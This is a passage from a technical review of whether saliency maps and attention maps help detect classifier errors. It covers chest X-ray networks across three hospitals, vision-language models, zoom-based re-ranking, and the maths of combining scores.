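With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.25. The other confidence signal is mirror agreement, which is high if the probability barely changes when the program flips the X-ray left to right.

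Between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives, depending on the network and the site, so a trust signal had many errors to detect.

To turn a saliency map into a trust signal, Chapagai and colleagues computed its anatomical enrichment. This is the share of the map's total that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If $L(u)$ is the value of the map at pixel $u$, $R$ is the chest and $\Omega$ is the whole image, then

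$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total, the enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Dividing by the chest's share of the image is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change the share of the map inside the chest even if the network relied on the same anatomy.

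Chapagai and colleagues fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

- Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Correct flags have more concentrated maps than wrong flags.
- Adding enrichment to confidence improves failure detection at a new hospital.

### Results for flagged findings

To test the last hypothesis, they fitted two logistic regressions on half of the NIH test patients. One combined the margin with mirror agreement, and the other also included enrichment. The table gives failure-detection AUROCs for flags on the remaining NIH patients and at the other two sites:

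| Network | Site | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | With enrichment added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 |
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 |
| ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 |
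| ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 |

Enrichment alone had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance level, in every case except DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Adding it to the confidence signals changed the AUROC by between −0.0233 and +0.0048, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

Confidence was a modest but useful guide. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, selecting flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping all of them (64.8% wrong against 63.6%).

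The maps changed between hospitals, though not always in the expected direction. For DenseNet-121, the maps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags, and in Hanoi for four of ten. For ViT-B/16, the maps for some findings became more concentrated. Such changes could help a hospital notice that its images differ from the training images, but they don't show that the network has got worse. DenseNet-121 separated X-rays with a finding from those without it better in Hanoi than at NIH, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829 for the same findings. Cleaner labels may explain part of the difference.

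The LIME and SHAP maps, which covered only some of the X-rays, gave similar results. With DenseNet-121, enrichment computed from LIME maps had an AUROC of 0.496 at NIH, 0.411 at Stanford and 0.600 in Hanoi. SHAP maps gave 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi. With ViT-B/16, the AUROCs for both methods were between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. These results matter most for ViT-B/16, because its Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform and agreed poorly with the other two methods. Chapagai and colleagues didn't try explanation methods designed for transformers.

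### Why the location of the evidence adds so little

For DenseNet-121, one might suspect that the map merely repeats the class score. As in the design that Zhou and colleagues studied, the score $z_c$ is the average of the class activation map $M_c$ over a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns, here plus a constant $b_c$, called the bias. Subtracting the bias and multiplying by the number of cells gives

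$$HW\,(z_c - b_c) = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

The map therefore rearranges evidence already counted in the score, so it isn't an independent measurement of whether the finding is present.

However, the identity fixes only the map's total, not where its values lie. DenseNet-121's grid has 10 by 10 cells, so $HW = 100$. Suppose the maps for two X-rays both add up to 300 and have no negative values. Both scores are then 3 above the bias, but their enrichment can differ. If 80% of one total lies inside a chest that covers half the image, its enrichment is 1.6, and if 50% of the other total does, its enrichment is 1. Across the real flags, too, enrichment and the margin were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of at most 0.15 in either direction, so overlap with confidence doesn't explain why enrichment failed.

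Enrichment failed because it was only weakly related to whether a flag was correct. A confident false positive needs strong evidence, which usually comes from inside the chest. If a network mistakes the shadow where two ribs cross for a nodule, the map is bright inside the chest, just as it would be for a real nodule. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so hardly any false positives came from evidence concentrated outside the chest. The identity doesn't apply to ViT-B/16, which has no averaging step, but enrichment failed there as well.

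Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, found something similar with a stricter measure of location. They compared maps from three networks with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities in the Hanoi dataset. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality, by 9.8% more than expected by chance. Someone who saw diseased tissue highlighted on the map might therefore accept the wrong prediction. The study used one dataset with coarse boxes, and its map selection excluded three important findings, including pneumothorax (air around the lung).

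Even a score that measured overlap with the finding itself might add less to confidence than hoped. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) reports that a model's confidence was positively correlated with how well Grad-CAM located the finding. Enrichment avoids this redundancy with confidence, but it uses a region so large that wrong flags also fall inside it.

### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

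In Hanoi, enrichment was informative for DenseNet-121, but adding it made failure detection worse because of the weight the regression had learned at NIH. Among NIH flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. Each increase of one standard deviation in enrichment therefore multiplied the estimated odds that a flag was correct by 0.93 ($e^{-0.071}$).

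In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. A regression fitted there gave enrichment a weight of +0.348, which multiplies the odds that a flag was correct by 1.42. The detector from NIH lowered the scores of the flags that were more likely to be correct.

Correcting the sign didn't make enrichment useful. The regression fitted in Hanoi improved the AUROC by 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024. The margin alone reached 0.685, higher than both detectors from NIH. Mirror agreement had also hurt performance, because it was slightly informative at NIH (0.549) but not in Hanoi (0.489).

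Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from case mix, meaning which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often each was wrong. Some findings have more concentrated maps than others. DenseNet-121's cardiomegaly flags had a median enrichment of 1.94 at both NIH and Hanoi, while the medians for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, were 1.44 and 1.33. Suppose for simplicity that every cardiomegaly flag has an enrichment of 1.9 and every infiltration flag 1.4. Enrichment then says nothing about which cardiomegaly flags are correct, or which infiltration flags are. But over all flags together it can appear informative in either direction:

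| | Correct cardiomegaly flags | Correct infiltration flags | AUROC of enrichment over all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Hospital B | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |

The real case mix did change, with cardiomegaly accounting for about 3% of DenseNet-121's flags at NIH and 15% in Hanoi. Most of the apparent signal in Hanoi disappeared when Chapagai and colleagues computed the AUROC of enrichment separately for each finding. The median was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

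This result also suggests that giving each finding its own weight wouldn't make enrichment useful. Chapagai and colleagues examined every combination of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. For DenseNet-121, enrichment was better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations, and the margin was in 14. For ViT-B/16, enrichment was better than chance in none of 23, and the margin was in 18. Most combinations had few flags, with confidence intervals about 0.2 wide, so enrichment could still be a weak signal for particular findings.

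Noisy labels may have contributed to the reversal. A program extracted the NIH labels from written radiology reports, which don't always mention everything visible in the image. If DenseNet-121 correctly flags a small effusion that the report left out, the evaluation counts the flag as wrong even though the model's map highlights real evidence. Such errors would make enrichment look worse at NIH than it is. The Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists, so they should contain fewer of them.

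The images differed too. In all the Hanoi images, the X-ray beam passed from the patient's back to the front, whereas 38% of the NIH test images used the opposite direction. Chapagai and colleagues leave open how much each difference contributed. Whichever mattered more, a hospital that wants to install such a check can't know its own mix of findings and errors in advance.

### Missed findings

Enrichment improved the detection of missed findings, but only with labels from the new hospital. A missed finding is one that was present but that the network did not flag. For DenseNet-121, missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives, so enrichment had an AUROC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 are informative if the signal is reversed, and trusting the less concentrated maps in Hanoi would have given an AUROC of 0.779.

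The likely explanation is that many missed findings are near misses, where the network found evidence in the chest but not enough to pass the threshold. The margin already captures much of this, since a near miss has a probability just below the threshold. With the weights learned at NIH, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by at most 0.0018 for DenseNet-121 and 0.0076 for ViT-B/16.

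The gains were larger when Chapagai and colleagues fitted new weights at each site. At Stanford, the AUROC rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16, and in Hanoi it rose by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. The weight for DenseNet-121 was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi, but −0.01 at NIH, so nobody could have learned the Stanford or Hanoi weight from the NIH images. The researchers added this analysis after the planned ones and treat it as exploratory.

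The gains were largest at Stanford, where the NIH thresholds also worked badly. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, even though it ranked the Stanford X-rays well, with an AUROC of 0.83. With thresholds this far off, margins are not comparable between findings. A margin of −1 might mean a probable miss for oedema and a safe negative for another finding. Enrichment may have partly compensated for the poor thresholds, in which case better ones would remove some of its benefit. Chapagai and colleagues recommend first using any labelled local images to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores.

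Zain and colleagues also found misses in which the map highlighted the abnormality, which they call "attentive" misses. These made up 51.4% of the misses of one transformer, Swin-B, including all its missed cases of cardiomegaly.

Two other studies that Chapagai and colleagues cite had broadly similar findings. Ademola and Bodhani (2026), in *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, used explanation quality together with confidence to decide which X-rays to leave to a person, and reported marginal gains within one dataset. Mamun, Khansur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that the share of the evidence inside the lungs stayed largely stable on external images while the model's calibration got worse. A hospital that monitored only the explanation maps would therefore have had little warning that the probabilities were becoming less accurate.

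### The right region with the wrong answer

The chest is a crude target because it is much larger than most findings. Studies of vision-language models can use a more precise one, since some datasets mark the exact part of the image that answers a question. These studies mostly use attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each image patch as it produces an answer. Attention maps may not explain the answer faithfully, but they are easy to extract.

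Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared models' attention to the marked evidence in an image with their attention to the rest of the image. In several model families, the deeper layers attended much more to the evidence, even when the answer was wrong. One model attended to the correct part of a picture but answered "nano receiver", a phrase that probably often appears near the brand name "logitech" in its training text. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language part of such a model, which is much larger than the vision part, can override what is in the image.

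This shows that attention on the right region doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It doesn't yet show that attention is useless as a trust signal, because a signal can be high for wrong answers and still be higher for correct ones. Several later papers bear on that difference:

- In *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), models read text presented as an image. Attention reached the evidence almost as well for wrong answers as for correct ones.
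- *Mind's Eye* (2026) uses visual puzzles with several possible answers. Attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. But even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on that option, the accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with over 80% for people.
- Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, studied questions about small details in large photographs. On a set of 191 questions, a few parts of the model called localization heads concentrated on the evidence far more often when the answer was correct. Attention to the evidence was also higher for correct answers in all 12 of their tests with six other models.

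The last two results are the best evidence that location can reveal errors, but both compare attention with something unknown at test time, either the correct option or a box around the evidence. A user would first need a program to find the relevant region, and that program could also make mistakes.

The sharpness of an attention map is easier to measure because it needs no box. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested it on three small open models and found almost no relation to correctness. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation was −0.012 for the entropy of the map and 0.001 for the number of separate bright areas. Yet hiding the top 30% of attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for one model and 11.3 for another, so a model can depend on a region even when the shape of the map doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

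Mann and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the attention in all 32 layers of one model, which gave an AUROC of 0.725. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at a single layer reached 0.956. Attention therefore contains some information about errors, though nobody could read it off a heatmap, and the internal state contains much more. The researchers trained and tested these classifiers on examples from the same source, so the scores don't show whether the learned weights would work on data from a new source, and in the X-ray study the weight on enrichment did not.

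The timing of the attention map also matters. The model in Wang and colleagues' main experiments writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its localization heads attended more to the evidence than to an equally large piece of background at the words that stated a visual fact, with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 means no preference. At the final answer, the score was 0.50. An attention map taken only at the answer would therefore suggest that the model had not used the evidence, even if it had done so a few sentences earlier.

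*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes an error that a check on the sharpness of the model's attention would have accepted. The model, PaliGemma, was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. It answered "No", although the collar was clearly visible and its attention formed a single focused area, sharper than in about 85% of the examples. But its probability for that answer was only 54.6%, so an ordinary confidence check would have marked the answer as doubtful.

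### Where the errors arise

Whether a map can reveal an error depends partly on where in the computation the error happens. A map could show that the network never used the relevant region. But if the network used the region and still gave the wrong answer, the map may look the same as it would for a correct answer.

Researchers disagree about which of these is more common in vision-language models, and about what goes wrong after the region has been found. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) attributes failures on small details to limited perception. In its experiments, the models often found the right region but couldn't make out what was there, and enlarging the region helped. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports that most errors occurred even though the model had encoded the visual evidence. In one case, increasing the attention to the target object changed the answer from "wood" to "glass".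 This demonstration isn't a usable correction, because it required knowing where the object was.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) points to memorised knowledge as a source of error. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the legs of a three-legged animal, it attended to the legs but often gave the wrong number. An attention map would look correct in such a case, because the mistake comes from what the model has learned about animals in general.

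Wang and colleagues argue instead that the hard part is selecting the evidence from thousands of image patches. Switching off the four most important localization heads lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random ones, so selection matters. But when they removed every image patch outside the evidence box, which makes selection unnecessary, their main model answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the full image. If poor selection caused most of its errors, accuracy should have risen more. On artificial scenes with small objects, however, the same change raised another model's accuracy by 16.8 points, so the main cause of errors probably varies with the model and the task.

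### Comparing evidence with training examples

Enrichment is only one way to reduce a saliency map to a number. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that others might work better, such as disagreement between saliency methods, which was large in their data. It is unclear how far their result applies to methods such as Guided Zoom and PCNN, which compare an image or its evidence regions with training examples.

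Enrichment differs from Guided Zoom mainly in that it doesn't depend on what the highlighted region looks like. A map centred on a nodule and a map centred on two crossing ribs can have exactly the same enrichment. Guided Zoom would crop both regions and classify them with a second network, which could in principle distinguish them. Enrichment also doesn't show whether the map is on the right part of the chest. At Stanford, only 57.5% of DenseNet-121's maps for findings in a benchmark set peaked inside the area that radiologists had marked, while other radiologists placed their points inside it 88.8% of the time.

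Such a check might help with false positives like those of Zain and colleagues. If a network highlights a real abnormality but gives it the wrong name, the highlighted region may look more like training examples of the correct finding than of the one the network named. Choosing between the two findings is like choosing between two species of tern. Guided Zoom and PCNN improved accuracy on fine-grained photographs, which suggests that a second network can sometimes make such choices better, but doesn't show that comparison with training examples caused the improvement.

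But the explanation for enrichment's failure could apply to what a region contains as well as where it is. If crossing ribs look enough like a nodule to mislead DenseNet-121, they may also mislead a second network trained on the same X-rays. Noisy labels would make this worse, because when a false nodule prediction matches an incorrect label, Guided Zoom would add a misleading patch to its reference pool.

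The reversal in Hanoi is the part of the result most likely to apply elsewhere. Guided Zoom gives the evidence a fixed share of the final score, while NeighborAgg learns how much weight to give the neighbours. Either weighting could suit one hospital and not another, because the value of the evidence depends on which findings are common and how often each is wrong. Patch matching improved accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar photographs, but those tests measured the accuracy of labels over all images, not whether the similarity scores identify individual errors better than confidence does.

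Newer methods can trace predictions to training examples more precisely. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, which estimates which training examples most affected a vision-language model's prediction, and which image regions and phrases in those examples accounted for the effect. MOSAIC breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at any position, then estimates how much each training example influenced the prediction through each feature. The paper applies the method to chest X-rays, image captions and questions about photographs.

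The features that MOSAIC selects affect predictions. In one experiment on questions about photographs, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the answers, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%. Influence is a stronger link between evidence and training data than similarity in feature space. But a training example can also strongly influence a wrong prediction. If a classifier flags a nodule that isn't there, MOSAIC might correctly trace the flag to real nodules in the training set, and a user who took that as support would accept the error.

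## When checking the evidence raises accuracy and when it lowers it

The number of correct labels a re-ranker can change to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy depends on how accurate the base classifier is and how many of its mistakes the re-ranker could correct.

### Counting corrected and broken labels

Write $a$ for the base classifier's top-1 accuracy. Its headroom $h$ is the top-k accuracy minus the top-1 accuracy, which is the share of images whose correct class is among the top k but not first. If a re-ranker corrects a share $f$ of those images and breaks a share $b$ of the labels that were already correct, the new accuracy is

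$$a' = a + hf - ab$$

so accuracy rises only if

$$b < \frac{hf}{a}$$

Bargal and colleagues started with a dog classifier whose top-1 accuracy was 0.869 and whose top-5 accuracy was 0.989, so the correct label was in the top five but not first in 12.0% of cases. A re-ranker that corrects 30% of these cases adds 3.6 points of accuracy, but the gain disappears if it also changes about 4.1% of the originally correct labels to wrong ones.

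A classifier with an accuracy of 0.98 and a headroom of 0.015 leaves the re-ranker much less room for error. Correcting 30% of the headroom adds only 0.45 percentage points, and the limit on $b$ falls to 0.46%. On 10,000 test images, the re-ranker would correct 45 labels and would have to break fewer than 45 of the 9,800 correct ones to raise accuracy overall.

A gain that small is also hard to confirm. If the re-ranker corrected 45 wrong labels and made 30 correct labels wrong, the net gain would be 15 images. The standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{45+30}$, or 8.7 images, so a test on 10,000 images could barely distinguish the gain from no gain.

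Published accuracies usually give only the net result. Guided Zoom's gain of 1.6 points on dogs is 13% of the headroom, but several combinations of corrected and broken labels would produce it:

| Headroom corrected | Correct labels broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0% | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 2.3% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 5.1% | 1.6 points |

In the last row, a rule that left every correct label alone would add another 4.4 points. In the first row, such a rule would add nothing, and the only way to improve would be to correct more mistakes. With both counts reported, an engineer could see which problem to work on.

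Re-ranking only the outputs with low confidence can break fewer labels. Suppose a re-ranker for the dog classifier corrects 30% of the headroom but breaks 4.5% of the correct labels, so accuracy falls by 0.3 points. Suppose also that half of the labels it breaks and 90% of those it corrects are among the less confident outputs. Re-ranking only those outputs would correct 27% of the headroom and break 2.25% of the correct labels, so accuracy would rise by 1.3 points.

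### When multiplying two scores is right

The share of labels that a check corrects or breaks depends partly on how it combines the new evidence with the old. PCNN multiplies the base probability by a second score, and probability theory specifies when a product is correct. Let $x_1$ be the evidence that the base classifier used and $x_2$ the new evidence. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x_1, x_2) \propto P(c)\,P(x_1, x_2 \mid c)$$

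Now assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the class. This means that for someone who already knows the species, seeing $x_1$ wouldn't help to predict $x_2$. The last term then splits into $P(x_1 \mid c)\,P(x_2 \mid c)$, and applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives

$$P(c \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{P(c \mid x_1)\,P(c \mid x_2)}{P(c)}$$

If all classes are equally common, $P(c)$ is the same for each of them, so it is enough to multiply the two probabilities for each class and compare the products. For example, if the base classifier gives the Caspian tern 0.6 and the elegant tern 0.4, and independent evidence gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.18 and 0.28. The elegant tern becomes the better choice, with a probability of 0.28 / (0.18 + 0.28) ≈ 0.61.

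At the other extreme, the new evidence repeats the old. The correct probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, but multiplying each by itself gives 0.36 and 0.16, or 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. The order stays the same, so an exact copy can't change the predicted label, but it does make the confidence too high.

Multiplying the odds from two classifiers can make a correct label wrong when their evidence partly overlaps. Suppose a bird's bill favours "elegant tern" by 3 to 1, and the beach behind it favours "Caspian tern" by 2 to 1. A base classifier that weighs both correctly favours "elegant tern" by 3 to 2. A second network that responds only to the beach favours "Caspian tern" by 2 to 1. Multiplying their odds counts the beach twice and the bill once, so the combined result favours "Caspian tern" by 4 to 3.

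A mixing weight can correct for the overlap. If $Q_c$ is the second network's probability for class $c$, an engineer can use

$$T_c = P_c \times Q_c^{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda = 1$ for independent evidence and $\lambda = 0$ for a copy. In the tern example, any $\lambda$ below about 0.58 keeps the correct label. Finding a good value takes labelled images, and it may not suit images from another source. In the chest X-ray study, the best weight for the saliency score even changed sign between hospitals.

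Guided Zoom's weighted sum, with 0.4 for the base classifier and 0.6 for the evidence, can lead to a different label from the same numbers. Here are two hypothetical cases:

| Base probabilities of A and B | Second scores of A and B | Products | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.08, so A | 0.48 and 0.52, so B |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.001 and 0.50 | 0.0009 and 0.05, so B | 0.36 and 0.34, so A |

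If the scores in the first case are accurate and independent, A is the correct label and the sum replaces it with a wrong one. In the second case, the sum limits the effect of the 0.001 score, which helps if that score is a mistake but loses useful information if it is right.

### Second networks and weak base classifiers

A second network trained on the same photographs and labels as the base classifier will be only partly independent of it. It adds more when the base classifier has left more evidence unused, and a weak classifier usually leaves more unused than a strong one.

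PCNN improves weak bird classifiers more than strong ones, which is consistent with this account. But weak classifiers also have more room to improve, which alone would produce the same pattern.

Guided Zoom's results help to separate the two explanations. On birds, replacing the ResNet-101 with the stronger MA-CNN cut the base classifier's error rate by about a quarter, from 17.7% to 13.5%, while Guided Zoom's gain fell by three fifths. On aircraft, the error rate fell by a fifth and the gain halved. If the room for improvement shrinks roughly in line with the error rate, it explains only part of the drop in gain, and overlapping evidence could explain the rest. But this is a comparison of two networks, and nobody has measured the overlap directly.

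PCNN's results with unfamiliar weak networks suggested that a weak base classifier may also need less weight, because the product of the two sets of probabilities is correct only if both are accurate.

### How much zooming could help a classifier

Some of Guided Zoom's benefit may come from enlargement alone. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much changing an image's framing could help classifiers. They resized each image to 36 scales, divided it into a 3 by 3 grid, and cropped a standard-sized view centred on each grid cell. This produced 324 versions of every image, some enlarged and some shrunk, which they gave to six classifiers ranging from AlexNet (2012) to CLIP.

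An image first counted as correct if any of its 324 versions received the right label. By this count, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, and AlexNet's rose from 56.16% to 90.03%. Like top-k accuracy, these figures are upper bounds, because picking the right version requires knowing the correct label.

Having 324 attempts also raises the ceiling by chance alone. A program that randomly guessed a different class each time would include the correct one for 32.4% of ImageNet images and for every image in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs from only 200 classes. Luck doesn't explain the ImageNet result, though. The ResNet-50 still reached 94.46% with only 36 versions, which Taesiri and colleagues selected using the labels, while 36 random guesses would reach 3.6%.

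A usable method has to combine the versions without the label. A simple one averages the class probabilities over the enlarged versions:

| Test images | ResNet-50, one view | ResNet-50, average | CLIP, one view | CLIP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75% | 77.30% | 75.03% | 74.45% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21% | 6.23% | 71.28% | 68.16% |
| Artworks (ImageNet-R) | 35.39% | 32.73% | 87.74% | 83.54% |
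| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 22.91% | 17.80% | 58.23% | 56.06% |
| Unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 36.18% | 34.22% | 66.32% | 58.10% |

On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 gained 1.55 points of accuracy, about 7% of the distance to its ceiling. It lost accuracy on artworks, sketches and ObjectNet, and CLIP lost accuracy on all five sets.

Choosing the class with the highest probability in any enlarged version, instead of averaging across versions, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 16.11% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by 2.51 points. Tuning the rule on only one of these datasets would therefore have lowered accuracy on the other.

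### Why a centre crop worked on ImageNet-A

Taesiri and colleagues also found that enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping only the centre raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (In their main results, they report 0.21% without the enlargement.) The gain is large for an operation that doesn't examine any evidence, and two features of the dataset help explain it.

ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. When a classifier's accuracy $a$ on these photographs is close to zero, changing the image can raise that accuracy but can hardly lower it. CLIP already labelled 71.28% of the same photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in or out on the centre.

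The objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture. When a ResNet-50 could use the best zoom scale for each image but not choose where to zoom, its highest possible accuracy on ImageNet-A was up to about 25 points lower at off-centre positions than at the centre. On ordinary ImageNet the difference was small. A method that improves accuracy on ImageNet-A may therefore be doing little more than zooming in on the centre.

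Taesiri and colleagues got more consistent gains by adjusting the network to each image. Their version of the MEMO method takes 16 random crops, changes the network's weights until its average prediction over the crops is more decisive, and then runs the adjusted network on the original image. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 77.50% on ImageNet and from 24.09% to 27.53% on sketches, where averaging over zooms had lowered accuracy. The original MEMO, which uses rotations, colour changes and other distortions instead of crops, did about as well (77.27% and 27.63%), so most of the gain seems to come from the adjustment and not from zooming.

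For 0.39% of ImageNet images, no ImageNet-trained classifier in the study gave a correct label to any of the 324 zoomed versions. Some of these images were too dark or blurred, and others showed an object in a rare form, contained an illusion, or included several objects that the reference labels didn't cover.

The researchers then assembled ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images, mostly from existing datasets, that CLIP had mislabelled at every zoom level. The best classifier they tested scored 39.00%. They estimate that 14.7% of the set's labels are unreliable, so some answers counted as wrong may be correct. A check that only reframes the image is unlikely to help with the real errors.

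### What a crop leaves out

Cropping removes context, which can also be evidence. Taesiri and colleagues hid the main object in ImageNet photographs and found that at least one zoom still led to the right label for 45.23% of them, although allowing 324 attempts per photograph inflates this figure. When they instead hid everything except the object, the share of photographs that ViT-B/32 labelled correctly in at least one zoom fell from 98.75% to 95.50%, so the model needed the background for about 3% of them. In two of their examples, a ResNet-50 no longer recognised a goose or a parachute without the background.

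A crop can also cut off part of the object. Depending on the classifier, between 1.2% and 3.0% of the sketches were labeled correctly only when zoomed out. Drawings have little texture to enlarge, and an animal's outline is useful only if all of it is in view.

Any check that relies on close-ups crops out some of the background. This removes the cause of the error when the background is a misleading shortcut, but it removes useful evidence when the background is what distinguishes two classes. Including the base classifier's probability in the final score can preserve some of the context, because that probability comes from the whole image.

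### Automatic cropping in vision-language models

Vision-language models face a similar choice when they answer questions about small details. Many of them shrink large images before processing them, and a crop can restore the lost detail. The cropping methods in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* use the model's own attention to decide where to crop. The main version works as follows:

1. Record how much attention each part of the image receives when the model begins its answer. Divide this by the attention the same part receives when the model has to describe the image in general, which leaves the attention specific to the question.
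2. Slide windows of several sizes over the resulting map and find the position with the highest total for each size.
3. Choose the size whose total stands out most from those of neighbouring positions.
4. Enlarge that window and give it to the model together with the full image.

This method raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 47.80% to 55.17% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, accuracy rose from 42.41% to 62.30%. On three general datasets with larger objects, it rose by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Keeping the full image probably helped avoid losses there.

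Cropping images to human-marked boxes helped more when the detail was small and the model was weaker. For the smallest text, it raised accuracy from 39.38% to 69.95% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.76% to 75.63% for the stronger GPT-4o. For the largest text, the gains were 6.3 and 2.6 points, respectively. Averaged over all sizes, cropping to the marked boxes raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 17 points on a slightly different set of questions, so the automatic method achieved less than half the gain possible with a well-placed crop. The automatic method was also weak on counting and on relations between objects, because it can select only one region.

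### When the crop misses

Cropping an image in the wrong place can make a model less accurate than not cropping it at all. *CropVLM* (2025) describes a cropping network trained on 99,000 examples with tight boxes around the relevant region. The network's predicted boxes were about the right size but consistently in the wrong place, and SmolVLM, a small model, answered less accurately with these crops than without any.

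Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Counts*, compared several ways of choosing a crop for Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*. Their own method tries 16 crops and keeps the one that makes the model's answer most decisive, so it uses the model's confidence to find the evidence. The model always received the full image as well:

| Added crop | Accuracy on 115 questions about attributes | Accuracy on 76 questions about relative position |
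|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Centre | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| Random | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Least decisive answer | 67.8% | 64.5% |
| Most decisive answer | 85.2% | 80.3% |
| Human-marked box | 100% | 72.4% |

Random and centre crops barely changed the results for attributes, which suggests that the crop's content matters, not just the extra view. For questions about relative position, even the marked box lowered accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues argue that a tight crop removes the context these questions need. That is plausible, but the difference is only two questions out of 76.

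*ResVision* (2026) reports a larger effect when the crop replaces the full image. On 50 images, a model located details correctly 72% of the time when it received both the enlarged crop and the full image. With the crop alone, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 58%. A detail near the crop's left edge may be on the right side of the full image, and the model can't recover that position from the crop alone.

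Tiwari and colleagues also derived a trust signal from crops by measuring how much more probable the model's answer becomes with a relevant crop than with an irrelevant one. On attribute questions, adding this signal to confidence raised the failure-detection AUROC from 0.922 to 0.992 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Saliency scores failed to add such value for X-rays, but the gain here may depend on crops at the marked box, which the setup includes and with which the model answered every attribute question correctly. If the signal uses those crops, it comes close to comparing the answer with the true one, and a user wouldn't have such a box. On position questions, the signal lost its advantage over confidence for all three models.

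### When the model has already seen the detail

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, counted how many answers a zoom breaks, which most studies of cropping leave out. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B 1,000 questions from TextVQA, first with the full image and then with an added crop at the human-marked region. They repeated this with the full image shrunk by different amounts. An answer counted as correct only if the model also found it more probable than all the alternatives together. The corrected answers follow from the other figures:

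| Reduction in pixels | Correct without crop | Correct with crop | Corrected | Broken | Share of correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times | 441 | 687 | 270 | 24 | 5.4% |
| 9 times | 573 | 734 | 194 | 33 | 5.8% |
| 4 times | 665 | 756 | 135 | 44 | 6.6% |
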